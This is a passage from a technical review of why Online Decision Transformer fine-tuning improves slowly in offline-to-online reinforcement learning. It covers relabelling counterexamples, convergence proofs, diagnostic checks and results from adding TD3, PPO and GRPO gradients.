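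More offline training would have provided much of that larger gain. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the rerun's score rose from 20.1 to 83.3, but the fully pretrained policy of Zheng and colleagues had reached 86.6 without any interaction. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the rerun's score rose from 23.0 to 42.3, compared with 42.7 for the fully pretrained policy. Hopper's medium data are again the exception, with a final score of 97.8, far above what offline training reached.

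Yan and colleagues also tested ODT on data from random policies, which the original experiments left out. ODT ended at 29.1 on Hopper, 14.1 on Walker2d and 2.2 on HalfCheetah, and on Ant it fell from 31.4 to 25.0. They used ODT as a baseline for a competing method of their own, but their ODT scores elsewhere closely match the original ones, so a faulty rerun is unlikely. They attribute the failure to target returns far above anything the pretrained policy can reach.

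### Whether the procedure converges

Zheng and colleagues left open whether ODT's training converges, and whether the resulting policy is good if it does. They show a run on Hopper in which the return levels off, and analyse what follows if the policy converges. The buffer then fills with the policy's own episodes, and the loss reduces to cloning them conditioned on the returns they achieved. This analysis does not establish how good the converged policy is.

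Around the same time, *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample for the upside-down loop. Its environment amounts to two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 60 per cent of the time and the other lamp otherwise. The program sets each lamp as the goal equally often. The best policy presses the goal lamp's own button, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

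Suppose the loop starts from this best policy and collects 100 episodes, 50 with each button. Lamp A lights in 30 of the episodes with button A and in 20 of those with button B. After relabelling, all 50 count as correct examples of lighting lamp A, so the refitted policy presses button A only 60 per cent of the time when the program asks for lamp A. After this one round of training, the success rate has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, barely better than pressing at random. Further rounds leave it there, and more data doesn't help.

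In a deterministic environment, by contrast, each button would always light its own lamp, so relabelling would never credit the wrong button. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyse this case, along with an idealised version of ODT, in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They prove that in a deterministic environment a single refit produces a policy that always meets any command that can be met, as long as the initial policy gives every action some probability. If the environment is close to deterministic, the policy stays close to optimal after any finite number of rounds. In other environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change the result abruptly.

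For an unlimited number of rounds, they prove that the policy is near-optimal in two special cases. They also prove this in general for a version that mixes some random actions into the policy, as ODT's entropy floor does, but that version keeps choosing some bad actions.

These proofs assume a finite number of states, unlimited episodes in each round and no replay buffer. With unlimited episodes, even a poor initial policy eventually produces every possible return by chance, so one refit is enough. A real run collects a few hundred episodes from a policy that may almost never produce a high return. The theorems don't establish how many rounds it would need to find one.

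## Why online improvement is often slow

ODT often fails to find high returns within its budget. When Yan and colleagues reran it on HalfCheetah's random data, its score went from 2.24 to 2.15 after online training. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* reports similar results from longer training runs. The table compares scores before and after online training in Yan and colleagues' 2024 experiments and in the 2026 experiments.

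| Dataset | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2026, before | 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 49.2 | 97.8 | 46.5 | 98.0 |
| Hopper random | 2.2 | 29.1 | 2.1 | 30.4 |
| Ant random | 31.4 | 25.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Pen, cloned | 46.9 | 22.9 | 43.3 | 16.2 |
| Pen, human | 41.5 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 19.8 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Hopper's medium data again produce a large gain. In the 2026 experiments, ODT's average score on six simulated-hand datasets fell from 13.59 before online training to 8.06 after it. The pen task accounts for the whole fall, since the average for the door and hammer tasks rose slightly. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, ODT did well on the hand tasks only when it started from expert data, with final scores averaging 99.1 on the four expert datasets and 8.6 on the eight human and cloned ones.

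The evidence from the smallest ant maze is mixed. ODT's final score was 15.9 in Yan and colleagues' runs, but 89.3 in the 2026 runs and 88.5 in the original ones. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward in the maze and set the target return to −100, which may explain part of the difference.

Delayed rewards don't seem to be the cause. When Yan and colleagues delivered the locomotion rewards only once every five steps, ODT's average over twelve datasets fell only from 55.1 to 53.4. Several other mechanisms could slow improvement, and more than one may operate at once.

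### Learning the wrong slope

ODT's supervised training teaches it how the action a changes with the return g, which Yan and colleagues write as ∂a/∂g, but improving a policy step by step requires knowing how the return changes with the action, ∂g/∂a.

They illustrate the difference with a task that has one state and one step. The action is a number from −1 to 1, and the reward is

r(a) = (a + 1)² if a ≤ 0, and r(a) = 1 − 2a if a > 0

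| Action | −1 | −0.95 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The best action is 0, but the dataset's actions are all far from it, with 100 close to −1 and 28 between 0.5 and 1. The paper's appendix gives the first range as −1 to 0.95, which would include 0, so 0.95 is presumably a misprint for −0.95. If so, no recorded reward exceeds 0.0025, while the program's target is 1.

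In the log, a return of −1 goes with an action near 1, a return just below 0 with an action near 0.5, and a return just above 0 with an action near −1. The log doesn't constrain the network's output when the requested return is 1. Suppose the network outputs −0.95. Yan and colleagues add noise of at most 0.01 to each action, so the new actions earn at most 0.0036. Relabelling turns them into examples of how to earn about 0.003, which the network had already learned. The network then outputs much the same action the next time the requested return is 1.

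A critic trained on the same rewards estimates how the reward changes with the action, which gives the update a direction. At −0.95 the slope is 0.1, so the update moves the action right, where the slope is steeper. To the right of 0 the slope is −2, so the update moves the action left. Updates from either side therefore lead to the peak at 0. DDPG, the actor–critic method that TD3 extends, and ODT with a DDPG gradient added both found the peak within 16 rounds of 64 new actions, but ODT alone did not.

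Inverting ODT's slope would not solve the problem, because actions of −0.5 and 0.375 both give a return of 0.25. Raising the return means increasing the action from −0.5 but decreasing it from 0.375.

The example shows that ODT can fail in this way, but whether it does depends on how the network generalises. If a network fitted only the 28 actions on the right, where a = (1 − g)/2, and extended that line to g = 1, it would output exactly 0. Following the local slope can also fail, because it would stop at a smaller peak if the reward had one near −1.

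The return labels can also carry information about direction, as another part of Yan and colleagues' analysis shows. Suppose that the returns after each action follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, centred on Q(s,a) and with the same scale σ for every action. For a target above all the centres, P(g|s,a) is proportional to exp((Q(s,a) − g)/σ). When this goes into the RCSL formula, the target cancels, which leaves

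π(a|s,g) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/σ)

where A(s,a) is the advantage. This is the policy update of advantage-weighted actor–critic (AWAC), a value-based method that imitates recorded actions in proportion to the exponential of their advantage. With σ = 2, an action whose advantage is 2 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of 2.7.

Yan and colleagues call the Laplace assumption strict and impractical, but the formula still shows that ODT needs enough episodes near the target to compare how often different actions lead there. If no episode came close, the network's comparison is a guess.

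### Targets far above the data

When ODT collects new episodes, it usually sets the target return to twice an expert's return. Yan and colleagues argue that high targets hurt because such returns are rare. They start from Theorem 1, which limits the shortfall between the target and the achieved return to ε(1/α_f + 2)H², and show how quickly 1/α_f grows as the target rises.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with variance v lies c or more above its mean with probability at most v/c². If the returns in the data have a limited range, their variance is limited too. The probability of reaching the target then falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the target's distance from the mean, so 1/α_f grows at least as fast as the square of the target.

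For continuous returns, α_f is a probability density, which could be high over a very narrow interval. Yan and colleagues therefore assume that its slope is at most K in absolute value. If the density equals p at the target, the probability above the target is at least p²/(2K), the area of a triangle of height p and width p/K. A third-power version of Chebyshev's inequality limits that probability to a constant divided by c³. Hence p falls at least as fast as c^(−1.5), and 1/α_f grows at least as fast as the target to the power 1.5.

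A finite log could miss rare high returns, so the result holds only with high probability. For example, with 1,000 recorded episodes and a uniform prior, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of further episodes would have a higher return than the best recorded one.

These growth rates are minimums. If returns have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then by the inequality 1/α_f is at least 25 for a target of 100 and at least 100 for a target of 150. If the returns followed a bell curve, only about one episode in 3.5 million would reach 100.

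Yan and colleagues conclude that the achieved return must fall as the target rises, because the bound is tight. This does not follow, for several reasons:

- Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on the shortfall. A higher limit permits a larger shortfall without causing one. The bound is tight in the sense that some problems come within a constant factor of it, and nothing shows that locomotion is one of them.
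- In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the limit is zero however large 1/α_f becomes. The simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so.
- The theorem requires α_f to be above zero. A target of twice an expert's return has no support in the data, so the theorem does not apply to it.
- The growth argument assumes that rewards are never negative, but HalfCheetah's random policy has an average return of about −280.

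Theorem 2, which covers limited data, supports the claim better because it contains 1/α_f even when the environment is deterministic. It also requires some coverage, though, so it applies to rare targets but not impossible ones.

The experiments show that the target return's distance from the data cannot fully explain slow improvement. HalfCheetah's random episodes have an average score of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 2.90, or about 360 units of return. ODT's online target of 12,000 is 34 standard deviations above that average, and the policy did not improve. On Hopper's medium data, ODT's target of 7,200 was also twice an expert's return and out of reach, but the policy gained 48.7 points. The medium data probably gave the network better behaviour to fall back on when the target was unattainable.

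### Refitting on episodes collected for other commands

Štrupl and colleagues use a two-lamp counterexample to show a problem that remains even with unlimited data and reachable targets. To explain it, they write each round of upside-down reinforcement learning as a formula that turns one policy into the next.

Let πₙ(a|s,g′) be the policy in round n when the program asks for g′, and let wₙ(g′|s) be the share of visits to state s in which g′ was the request. The overall frequency of action a in state s is then

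βₙ(a|s) = Σ wₙ(g′|s) · πₙ(a|s,g′)

where the sum runs over all the requests g′. Relabelling replaces each request with the result, so the refitted policy for g is the share of episodes ending in g that used action a. By Bayes' rule, this is

πₙ₊₁(a|s,g) = βₙ(a|s) · Pₙ(g|s,a) / Pₙ(g|s)

The RCSL formula for a fixed log has the same form, except that βₙ, an average over past requests, replaces the behaviour policy. The full version also conditions on the number of steps left. Because βₙ is the same for every g, the policy's ability to distinguish goals does not carry over from one round to the next. Only the factor Pₙ(g|s,a) can distinguish them again.

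In the lamp example, each button lights its own lamp with probability α = 0.6. The program asks for each lamp half the time, so even the best policy presses each button half the time on average. The formula then gives

π₁(button A | lamp A) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

which accounts for the fall in the success rate from 0.60 to 0.52. In the next round, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 again, so the formula returns the same policy and the rate never recovers. A loop that starts with random presses also reaches 0.52 after one round and stays there. To someone watching the training curve, this would look like a small early gain followed by a plateau.

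| Reliability of the buttons, α | Best success rate | Success rate after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loss is (2α − 1)(1 − α), which is largest at α = 0.75 and shrinks to zero as the buttons become reliable. Pressing the most probable button instead of sampling would give the best success rate here.

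The problem extends beyond this example. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the loop cannot converge to the best policy if, in some state one step from the end, two goals need different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. To be nearly perfect for one goal, the shared average must put almost all its weight on that goal's actions, and it cannot do this for both goals.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens if the loop trains only on episodes that met their request. The average over requests disappears, and the update becomes reward-weighted regression, an older method that converges to the best policy. With the lamps, the odds of pressing the right button grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. After ten rounds from a random start, the policy presses the right button 98 per cent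 of the time and succeeds 59.7 per cent of the time. However, this method discards every episode that missed its request, which would leave almost no training data for a return that the policy rarely achieves.

ODT avoids some of this averaging because it always uses the same target return. Its buffer still mixes new episodes with old ones, which slows improvement even when the target is reachable. In the belt-and-lift log, the lift led to a return of 10 eight times as often as the belt, so each refit that uses only new episodes multiplies the odds of choosing the lift by eight. The probability of choosing the lift rises from 20 to 67 per cent after one refit and to 94 per cent after two. If new episodes make up only a fifth of the buffer, the probability after the second refit is 77 per cent.

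Keeping the best episodes in the buffer can help or hurt. If the only returns are 0 and 1, the buffer eventually contains only episodes that aimed for 1 and achieved it, and the loop again becomes reward-weighted regression. If high returns are rare and due to luck, and attempts at them often end badly, keeping the best episodes steers the policy away from aiming for moderate returns, which would do better on average.

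### A shrinking range of returns

A policy can improve by conditioning on return only if its training episodes differ in return. As online training continues, the buffer fills with episodes from one policy, and their returns become more alike. This probably explains why, in Zheng and colleagues' results for Hopper, online training flattened most of the curve of achieved return against target return. A flat curve is a problem only if the policy is not yet good, because raising the target no longer selects better behaviour.

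If returns in the buffer are normally distributed, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Imitating those trajectories perfectly would raise the average return by 17.5 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but by only 3.5 if it is 2.

New variation has to come from noise in the actions. ODT's entropy floor keeps this noise from vanishing, but noise that is independent at every step rarely produces a coordinated change. Suppose picking up the hammer requires a nudge in the same direction on 20 consecutive steps, and the noise gives the right direction half the time. The full sequence then appears about once in a million attempts. Attempts that almost succeed get about as little reward as those that fail completely, so their return labels do not distinguish them.

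The spread of returns at the start does not predict how well ODT performs. The random Hopper data have a standard deviation of only 1.16 points, yet ODT gained 27 points there. Returns in the random HalfCheetah data vary more, and if they are normally distributed, the best tenth should average about 5 points. ODT ended at 2.15, lower than good imitation of those episodes could reach. One possible reason for the difference is that Hopper earns reward for each step it stays upright, so noise that delays a fall immediately raises the return.

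The pen results may involve a related problem. The 25 human demonstrations contain 4,800 steps and have an average score of 203, far above the policy's own scores. After about 430 online episodes of 100 steps each, the demonstrations make up only a tenth of the steps in the training data, and the rest come from the policy's weaker attempts. Neither study tested whether this dilution causes the drop.

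### What the convergence proof covers

Štrupl and colleagues proved in 2025 that one refit is enough in a finite deterministic environment, which appears to contradict these accounts. If an episode took action a in state s and later met command g, repeating its actions from s will always meet g, because the environment is deterministic. The refitted policy gives probability only to actions like a. Each leads to a state from which g is still reachable, where the same reasoning applies, so the policy meets g with certainty. Štrupl and colleagues note that researchers already largely understood this result.

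Progress can be slow despite the proof, because the proof assumes unlimited episodes. For example, if a lock has ten steps with four possible actions at each, and only one sequence opens it, a policy that acts at random will open it about once in a million (4¹⁰) episodes. In 500 episodes the policy will almost certainly never open the lock, so it will have no successes to learn from when it is refit.

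The proof also covers only commands that can be met. If no episode fulfilled a command, the refit leaves the policy undefined for that command, and Štrupl and colleagues have it choose actions uniformly at random. A loop that followed their definition exactly and always commanded twice an expert's return would act at random forever. ODT does better only because its network generalises from returns that did occur.

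Constant exploration also limits performance in theory. Suppose a policy picks a random action 10 per cent of the time, and one of four actions is best at each step. It then takes the best action at most 92.5 per cent of the time, so its chance of doing so on 20 steps in a row is at most 21 per cent. ODT avoids much of this loss during evaluation by using the mean action, but the episodes it collects for training still contain exploration noise.

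### Fixes that did not work

ODT did not improve on hand tasks with cloned data even when Yan and colleagues raised the target return gradually, which should have helped if distant targets were the main problem. They started from the average return in the dataset and closed 1 per cent of the remaining gap to the final target after each episode. They suggest that the tasks are too hard for random exploration without a gradient to guide it.

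Their schedule was not a strong test of the idea. It closes half the gap after 69 episodes and 99 per cent after 459, whether or not the policy has improved. At 200 steps per episode, 459 episodes take less than a tenth of the million steps available. Srivastava and colleagues' loop raised the returns it requested only as the policy's returns improved, but similar schedules did worse than a fixed high target when Zheng and colleagues tried them with ODT.

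Poor exploration does not seem to be the main problem, because showing the policy good behaviour did not prevent ODT's failures. Yan and colleagues tested this with *jump-start reinforcement learning*, in which a guide policy controls the first part of each episode and the learner controls the rest. The guide initially controlled 100 steps, and this number fell by 1 per cent after every episode. ODT still lost skills when the guide was the pretrained policy itself, and it still failed at the hammer task when the guide was an IQL policy trained on expert data.

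The expert guide supplies only about 10,000 steps over the whole run because its share shrinks quickly. When ODT started from roughly a million expert steps, it reached 123 on the hammer task, so the network can represent the skill. Yan and colleagues also suspect there was too little expert data. The guided experiment shows that a small amount of good experience is not enough, but it does not rule out exploration as the cause.

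Another remedy is to change what the policy conditions on, as PDT does by replacing the return with a learned encoding of the future trajectory. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, PDT gained more than ODT during online training, mostly because its performance started near zero.

| Average final score (gain) | ODT | PDT |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, twelve datasets | 55.1 (+18.6) | 42.0 (+40.4) |
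| Simulated hand, twelve datasets | 38.7 (+3.8) | 25.3 (+24.9) |
| Ant mazes, six datasets | 2.7 (−15.0) | 5.0 (+5.0) |

PDT ended at 0.7 on HalfCheetah's random data. It clearly succeeded only on the hammer task with human data, where it reached 32.8 and ODT reached 1.0. These results suggest that a richer condition does not make up for a lack of good behaviour in the data, although PDT and ODT also differ in how they pretrain.

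### Telling the causes apart

A builder should first compare the online result with the same policy trained offline to convergence. If the two perform equally well, the online steps have contributed little beyond extra training, and the checks below help narrow down the reason.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat recorded actions from the same starting state | Returns differ widely | Relabelling credits luck |
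| Continue the loop from the best policy available, with many episodes per round | The score drops after one refit and more episodes do not help | Refitting averages over other requests |
| Collect 30 episodes at the current target and 30 at the buffer's best return | The lower target earns more | The target is too far from the data |
| Restore a saved state and try small changes to the action | Better actions are nearby, but raising the target does not move the policy towards them | The policy lacks a local direction |
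| Plot achieved return against target every 50 episodes, with the spread of returns in the buffer | The curve flattens and the spread shrinks while scores are still low | The buffer's returns have become too alike |
| Add several hundred episodes from a stronger policy | The score rises and stays up | Exploration was not finding good behaviour |

The first two checks should be interpreted together. If repeated actions always give the same return, the lamp problem cannot be the cause of a drop after refitting, and a buffer that has lost its good episodes is a more likely cause. The check on nearby actions requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. This check should cover many states, because finding a better action in one state is weak evidence about the whole episode.

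A higher score after adding episodes from a stronger policy is clear evidence that poor exploration was limiting improvement. If the score doesn't rise, the added episodes may be too small a share of the buffer, as in the hammer experiment, so the builder should try a larger share before ruling out exploration as the cause.

For HalfCheetah's random data, the available evidence suggests that ODT improves slowly because its update lacks information about which way to change the actions. The simulator is deterministic, so luck can't be the cause. The target return was far out of reach, but so was Hopper's, so that alone probably doesn't explain the slow improvement. When Yan and colleagues added a TD3 gradient to ODT, the policy improved greatly from a nearly identical starting score, so small changes in its actions could lead to better behaviour once the update included that information.

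## Adding reinforcement learning gradients during online training

ODT's supervised loss does not estimate which way to change an action to raise the return. An algorithm can get that estimate from a critic, by calculating how the critic's value changes with the action, or from the environment, by trying several actions from the same state and comparing their returns. Yan and colleagues added a critic and kept ODT's supervised loss. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) compares actions tried in the environment and drops the supervised loss once online training begins. Both methods score far above ODT, but Luo and Zhu's needs much more interaction with the environment.

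### A critic beside the supervised loss

Yan and colleagues' method, ODT+TD3, keeps ODT's procedure, including hindsight relabelling, and trains two critics on the same experience with the Bellman update. The policy minimises

L = L_sup − α · Q(s, â)

where L_sup is the supervised loss, â is the action that the policy outputs in state s, and Q is a critic's estimate of its value. The weight α is 0.1. The gradient of the second term runs from the critic's output back to the action and from there into the transformer's weights, so each update moves the action slightly towards higher estimated return.

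In the one-state task where ODT got stuck near −0.95, a small weight on the reinforcement learning gradient can be enough to move the policy to the peak. Suppose that the supervised loss is squared error, the critic is exact and each round trains only on the actions collected in the previous one. To the left of the peak, the reward is (a + 1)². If the last actions were at b, the loss (a − b)² − 0.1(a + 1)² is smallest where a + 1 = (b + 1)/0.9. The action's distance from −1 therefore grows by about 11 per cent per round. It starts at 0.05, is 0.056 after one round and reaches 1, the peak, after 29. The supervised loss keeps the policy close to its recent actions, but those actions move as the buffer fills with new episodes.

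Both critics are small networks that take only the current state and action as input, not the history or the requested return. They need little computation, and the method takes about 20 per cent more training time than ODT. Because the critics' values don't depend on the requested return, their gradient pushes the policy toward the same high-value actions for every request. Only the supervised term trains the policy to act differently for different target returns.

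Yan and colleagues chose TD3 over PPO, SAC and IQL. TD3 is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions an older policy took, so it can reuse ODT's replay buffer. PPO is designed for data from the current policy, and its gradients performed poorly in their experiments.

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, ODT+TD3 averaged 88.38 after online training, against 55.14 for ODT. TD3 gradients without the supervised loss averaged 87.64, so nearly all of the improvement came from the critic. The paper's text gives a wider gap between ODT+TD3 and TD3 alone, 88.51 to 84.23, which does not match its table. With delayed rewards, TD3 alone scored slightly higher than ODT+TD3.

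The supervised loss matters more on the simulated-hand tasks, where TD3 alone often collapsed. Those tasks have 24 to 28 action dimensions and few demonstrations, so a critic can overestimate the value of many untried actions, and the supervised loss probably keeps the policy away from them. Neither TD3 nor the supervised loss solved the large ant mazes, where the combination scored 0.0.

### Why relabelling breaks PPO and GRPO

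PPO and its relative GRPO need more than a critic's slope. They reuse actions sampled from a slightly older policy and correct for the difference with an *importance ratio*:

w = π_new(a|s,g) / π_old(a|s,g)

The update weights each action by w, the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old policy's. It maximises the smaller of w·A and clip(w)·A, where A is the advantage and the clip keeps w between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2. The weight is correct only if the denominator is the probability with which the old policy chose the action. Hindsight relabelling replaces the requested return g after the policy has acted on it, so a denominator computed with the new g can be wrong.

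In the belt-and-lift example, a policy conditioned on a return of 10 chooses the lift 67 per cent of the time. Suppose the episode returns 0, and the program relabels it with 0 before computing the numerator. In the log, only 9 per cent of the episodes that returned 0 used the lift.

| Action taken when asked for 10 | Lift | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the request for 10 | 67% | 33% |
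| Probability under the new label, 0 | 9% | 91% |
| Ratio without relabelling, before any update | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratio with relabelling, before any update | 0.14 | 2.73 |

The policy has not changed yet, so both ratios should be 1. Suppose the advantage is −1, since the return was poor. For the lift, the smaller of −0.14 and −0.8 is −0.8, the clipped value. It does not change with the policy, so the network learns nothing from the failure. For the belt, the smaller of −2.73 and −1.2 is −2.73, so the same failure counts nearly three times as much as it should.

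Computing both probabilities under the new label would make the ratio start at 1 but would not fix the method. The lift would still make up 67 per cent of the sample, although the policy under that label chooses it only 9 per cent of the time. The update would also change the policy's behaviour for a desired return of 0, while the next episode will again use a desired return of 10.

Continuous actions make the distortion far worse. Suppose a joint's action has a standard deviation of 0.1, with a mean of 0.5 under the requested return and 0.2 under the achieved one. For an action of 0.55, the ratio of its density under the achieved return to its density under the requested return is 0.0025. If the same is true of all three of Hopper's joints, the ratio for the whole action is about one in 66 million.

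Luo and Zhu tested their method with and without relabelling. With it, performance on Hopper improved early and then collapsed, and the policy never learned the hand's door task. They therefore keep the return that the policy was asked for. TD3 avoids this problem because it uses no ratio and evaluates whatever action the current policy outputs, so Yan and colleagues could keep relabelling. PPO does use a ratio, which is probably why their attempt with it failed.

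### GRPO-DT, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) was developed to train language models. It samples several answers to one question, gives each whole answer a single score, and uses the group's average score as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Luo and Zhu found that using a single score for a whole trajectory fails in control. On Ant's medium data, a policy did not learn when every action was credited with the return of its full trajectory. One bad action among a thousand can make a robot fall, and there is no way to tell from a single score which action it was.

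Their version, GRPO-DT, compares short stretches of behaviour that start from the same state. These are the settings for Hopper:

```
repeat:
    run 1 episode at a fixed high target; add it to a buffer of 32
    draw 16 episodes from the buffer, longer ones more often
    for each episode:
        pick 4 reset points, favouring uncertain states
        for each reset point (state s, remaining target g):
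            repeat 8 times:
                restore the simulator to s
                run 15 steps, sampling each action
                run up to 400 more steps with the mean action
                score = discounted sum of rewards over both parts
            advantage = (score - group mean) / group std. deviation
            drop attempts that scored close to the group mean
    update the policy on the 15-step parts, using the clipped ratio
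```

If four attempts from one state scored 8, 12, 12 and 16, their advantages would be −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. The program would drop the two attempts that scored 12 because they give little information about what to change. The advantages apply only to the 15 sampled steps. The later steps are used to measure the results of those 15, and the policy takes its mean action there to avoid adding more randomness to the score.

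Luo and Zhu tested each part separately. Grouping attempts from different states made learning unstable, because an action could then look good only because its starting state was good. Crediting longer stretches destabilised training, and crediting very short ones also gave worse results. With too few evaluation steps, training became unstable or collapsed.

The importance ratio is the product of the ratios at all 15 steps of the stretch, because the advantage is also for the whole stretch. If a policy makes each recorded action 2 per cent more likely, the ratio is 1.02¹⁵, or about 1.35, which exceeds the clipping limit of 1.2 used for Hopper. The geometric mean of the 15 ratios would be 1.02. Luo and Zhu found that the product worked better, and suggest that it discards outdated attempts sooner.

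They also report faster learning when the program favours reset points where the policy is uncertain. The probability of choosing a state is proportional to exp(v), where v is the policy's variance in that state, averaged over the action dimensions. As written, this rule makes a state where the standard deviation is 0.3 only 8 per cent more likely to be chosen than one where it is 0.1, so the size of the reported benefit is surprising.

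Many environments cannot return to a saved state. For these, Luo and Zhu sample several candidate actions in one state and score them with a critic trained as in TD3. This method needs no extra rollouts, and it performed well on Ant's medium-replay data, the only dataset on which they report it. However, it brings back the bootstrapped critic that GRPO was meant to avoid.

The other method, PPO-DT, also drops relabelling and trains a value network to estimate an advantage for every step, so it applies the ratio at each step. It runs 8 or 16 complete episodes per round without resets.

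### The scores

Luo and Zhu ran every method themselves and gave ODT+TD3 more training than in its original experiments. The table shows average normalised scores.

| Tasks | Before online training | ODT | IQL | ODT+TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random data (3 datasets) | 12.7 | 20.1 | 40.8 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay (6) | 59.9 | 85.1 | 102.2 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
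| Simulated hand, human and cloned (6) | 13.6 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Smallest ant maze (2) | 57.5 | 76.5 | 45.6 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

The result is clearest on the random datasets, which contain almost no good behaviour. Both pure-gradient methods still reach expert level there, while ODT barely improves. On the hand tasks, even ODT+TD3 scores about 90 points above ODT, so most of the benefit comes from having any gradient towards higher return.

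GRPO-DT's average lead over ODT+TD3 is uneven across tasks. On the medium and medium-replay data, about four-fifths of it comes from Walker2d, where GRPO-DT scored 158.3 and 137.4 and ODT+TD3 scored about 103 on both. On Hopper's medium-replay data, GRPO-DT scored only 83.6, below ODT's 87.7 and ODT+TD3's 107.9. PPO-DT is even less reliable, scoring 130.6 on one hammer dataset but 0.2 on the cloned door data and zero on one of the two maze datasets.

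The TD3 mixture stays ahead only on the smallest maze, and by less than three points. Luo and Zhu did not test the larger mazes on which Yan and colleagues' method failed. They also left out HalfCheetah, where ODT had not improved at all with random data, so their results don't show whether pure gradients would do better there than TD3.

### How much interaction the scores cost

Each score averages three training runs, and the results of those runs sometimes vary widely. On Walker2d's random data, GRPO-DT's standard deviation was 33 points, so its 8-point deficit to PPO-DT there does not show that PPO-DT is better. Luo and Zhu also adjusted several of their own settings by environment and sometimes by dataset, including the margin for dropping attempts, but ran ODT and ODT+TD3 with the defaults in Yan and colleagues' code.

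The larger problem is that their learning curves plot progress against rounds of the outer loop, and a round uses very different amounts of resources in different methods.

| Per round on Hopper | ODT and ODT+TD3 | PPO-DT | GRPO-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps, at most | 1,000 | 8,000 | 213,480 |

GRPO-DT's figure comes from 512 attempts of up to 415 steps each, plus one full episode. Attempts that end in a fall use fewer steps, but a single round can still exceed the 200,000 steps that Zheng and colleagues allowed for ODT's entire online phase. The attempts take up to 110,080 steps per round on Ant and 16,896 on the pen task.

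Luo and Zhu put the difference in interaction at several to tens of times, and they describe counting rounds as a compromise. Based on the settings they list, the difference could exceed 200 times per round on Hopper. The scores therefore compare what the methods reach when interaction is barely limited, and do not show which method would be best after the same 200,000 steps.

GRPO-DT takes more environment steps than ODT but needs much less computation for learning. ODT makes 300 gradient updates per round, each on 256 examples. Luo and Zhu report 8 × 256 for GRPO-DT, which presumably means 8 updates of the same size, or about 38 times fewer. Whether this saves time depends on how quickly the extra steps can be collected. In a simulator that runs thousands of copies in parallel, they may take less time than the updates they replace. A physical robot acting 20 times per second would need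 about three hours for one round, and nobody could return it to exactly the same mid-stride position eight times.

Both approaches also lose the safety limit that training on a fixed log provides. GRPO-DT penalizes moving away from a reference policy, but it replaces that reference with a newer copy after every four updates, so the penalty slows each change without limiting how far the policy can eventually move from the data.

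### What the return token still does

GRPO-DT starts every online episode in a given environment from the same target return. The target is 7,200 on Hopper and 10,000 on Walker2d, both twice an expert's return, and 2 on the mazes, where the highest possible return is 1. On nearly all the datasets, the policy takes only the current step as input, so the transformer has no history to use and works much like an ordinary network whose input is a state and a target return.

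Because the program still subtracts each reward from the target return, the remaining target indicates roughly how much reward the policy has already collected, which in locomotion also reflects how long the robot has been running. This could help the policy, but the GRPO objective does not make a lower target produce a lower return. The update favors actions that earn more, and it trains the network only on targets that arise while the policy is trying to maximize return. There is therefore no reason to expect the policy to earn half the expert's return when that is the target.

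ODT+TD3 keeps more of this control in principle, because its supervised term still trains the policy to match actions to achieved returns. The critic term tends to weaken this control, and its influence grows with the scale of the rewards unless the implementation normalises the critic's values.

If the only goal is the highest score, the return token's main remaining benefit may be a better starting policy, which top-% cloning can also provide. Luo and Zhu found that GRPO also worked when fine-tuning Reinformer, which predicts its own targets, so GRPO does not need a target set by hand. They did not try it on a cloned policy without return input. For a policy that is already trained, replacing the returns with zeros, as Kim and colleagues did, is an easier way to check whether the policy uses them.

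### Critic-free training without resets

Two later papers test whether GRPO can work in control without Luo and Zhu's set-up, although neither fine-tunes a Decision Transformer. *GR2PO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the resets. It runs many copies of an environment in parallel and compares their discounted returns-to-go at the same time step, even though the robots are in different states by then. It trains a policy from scratch without a critic.

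| Average return in evaluation | GRPO on immediate rewards | GR2PO | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (80 million steps) | 1,013 | 6,335 | 6,610 | 6,847 |
| Walker2d (80 million steps) | 130 | 5,024 | 5,965 | 5,294 |
| Humanoid (400 million steps) | 87 | 8,331 | 9,484 | 7,279 |

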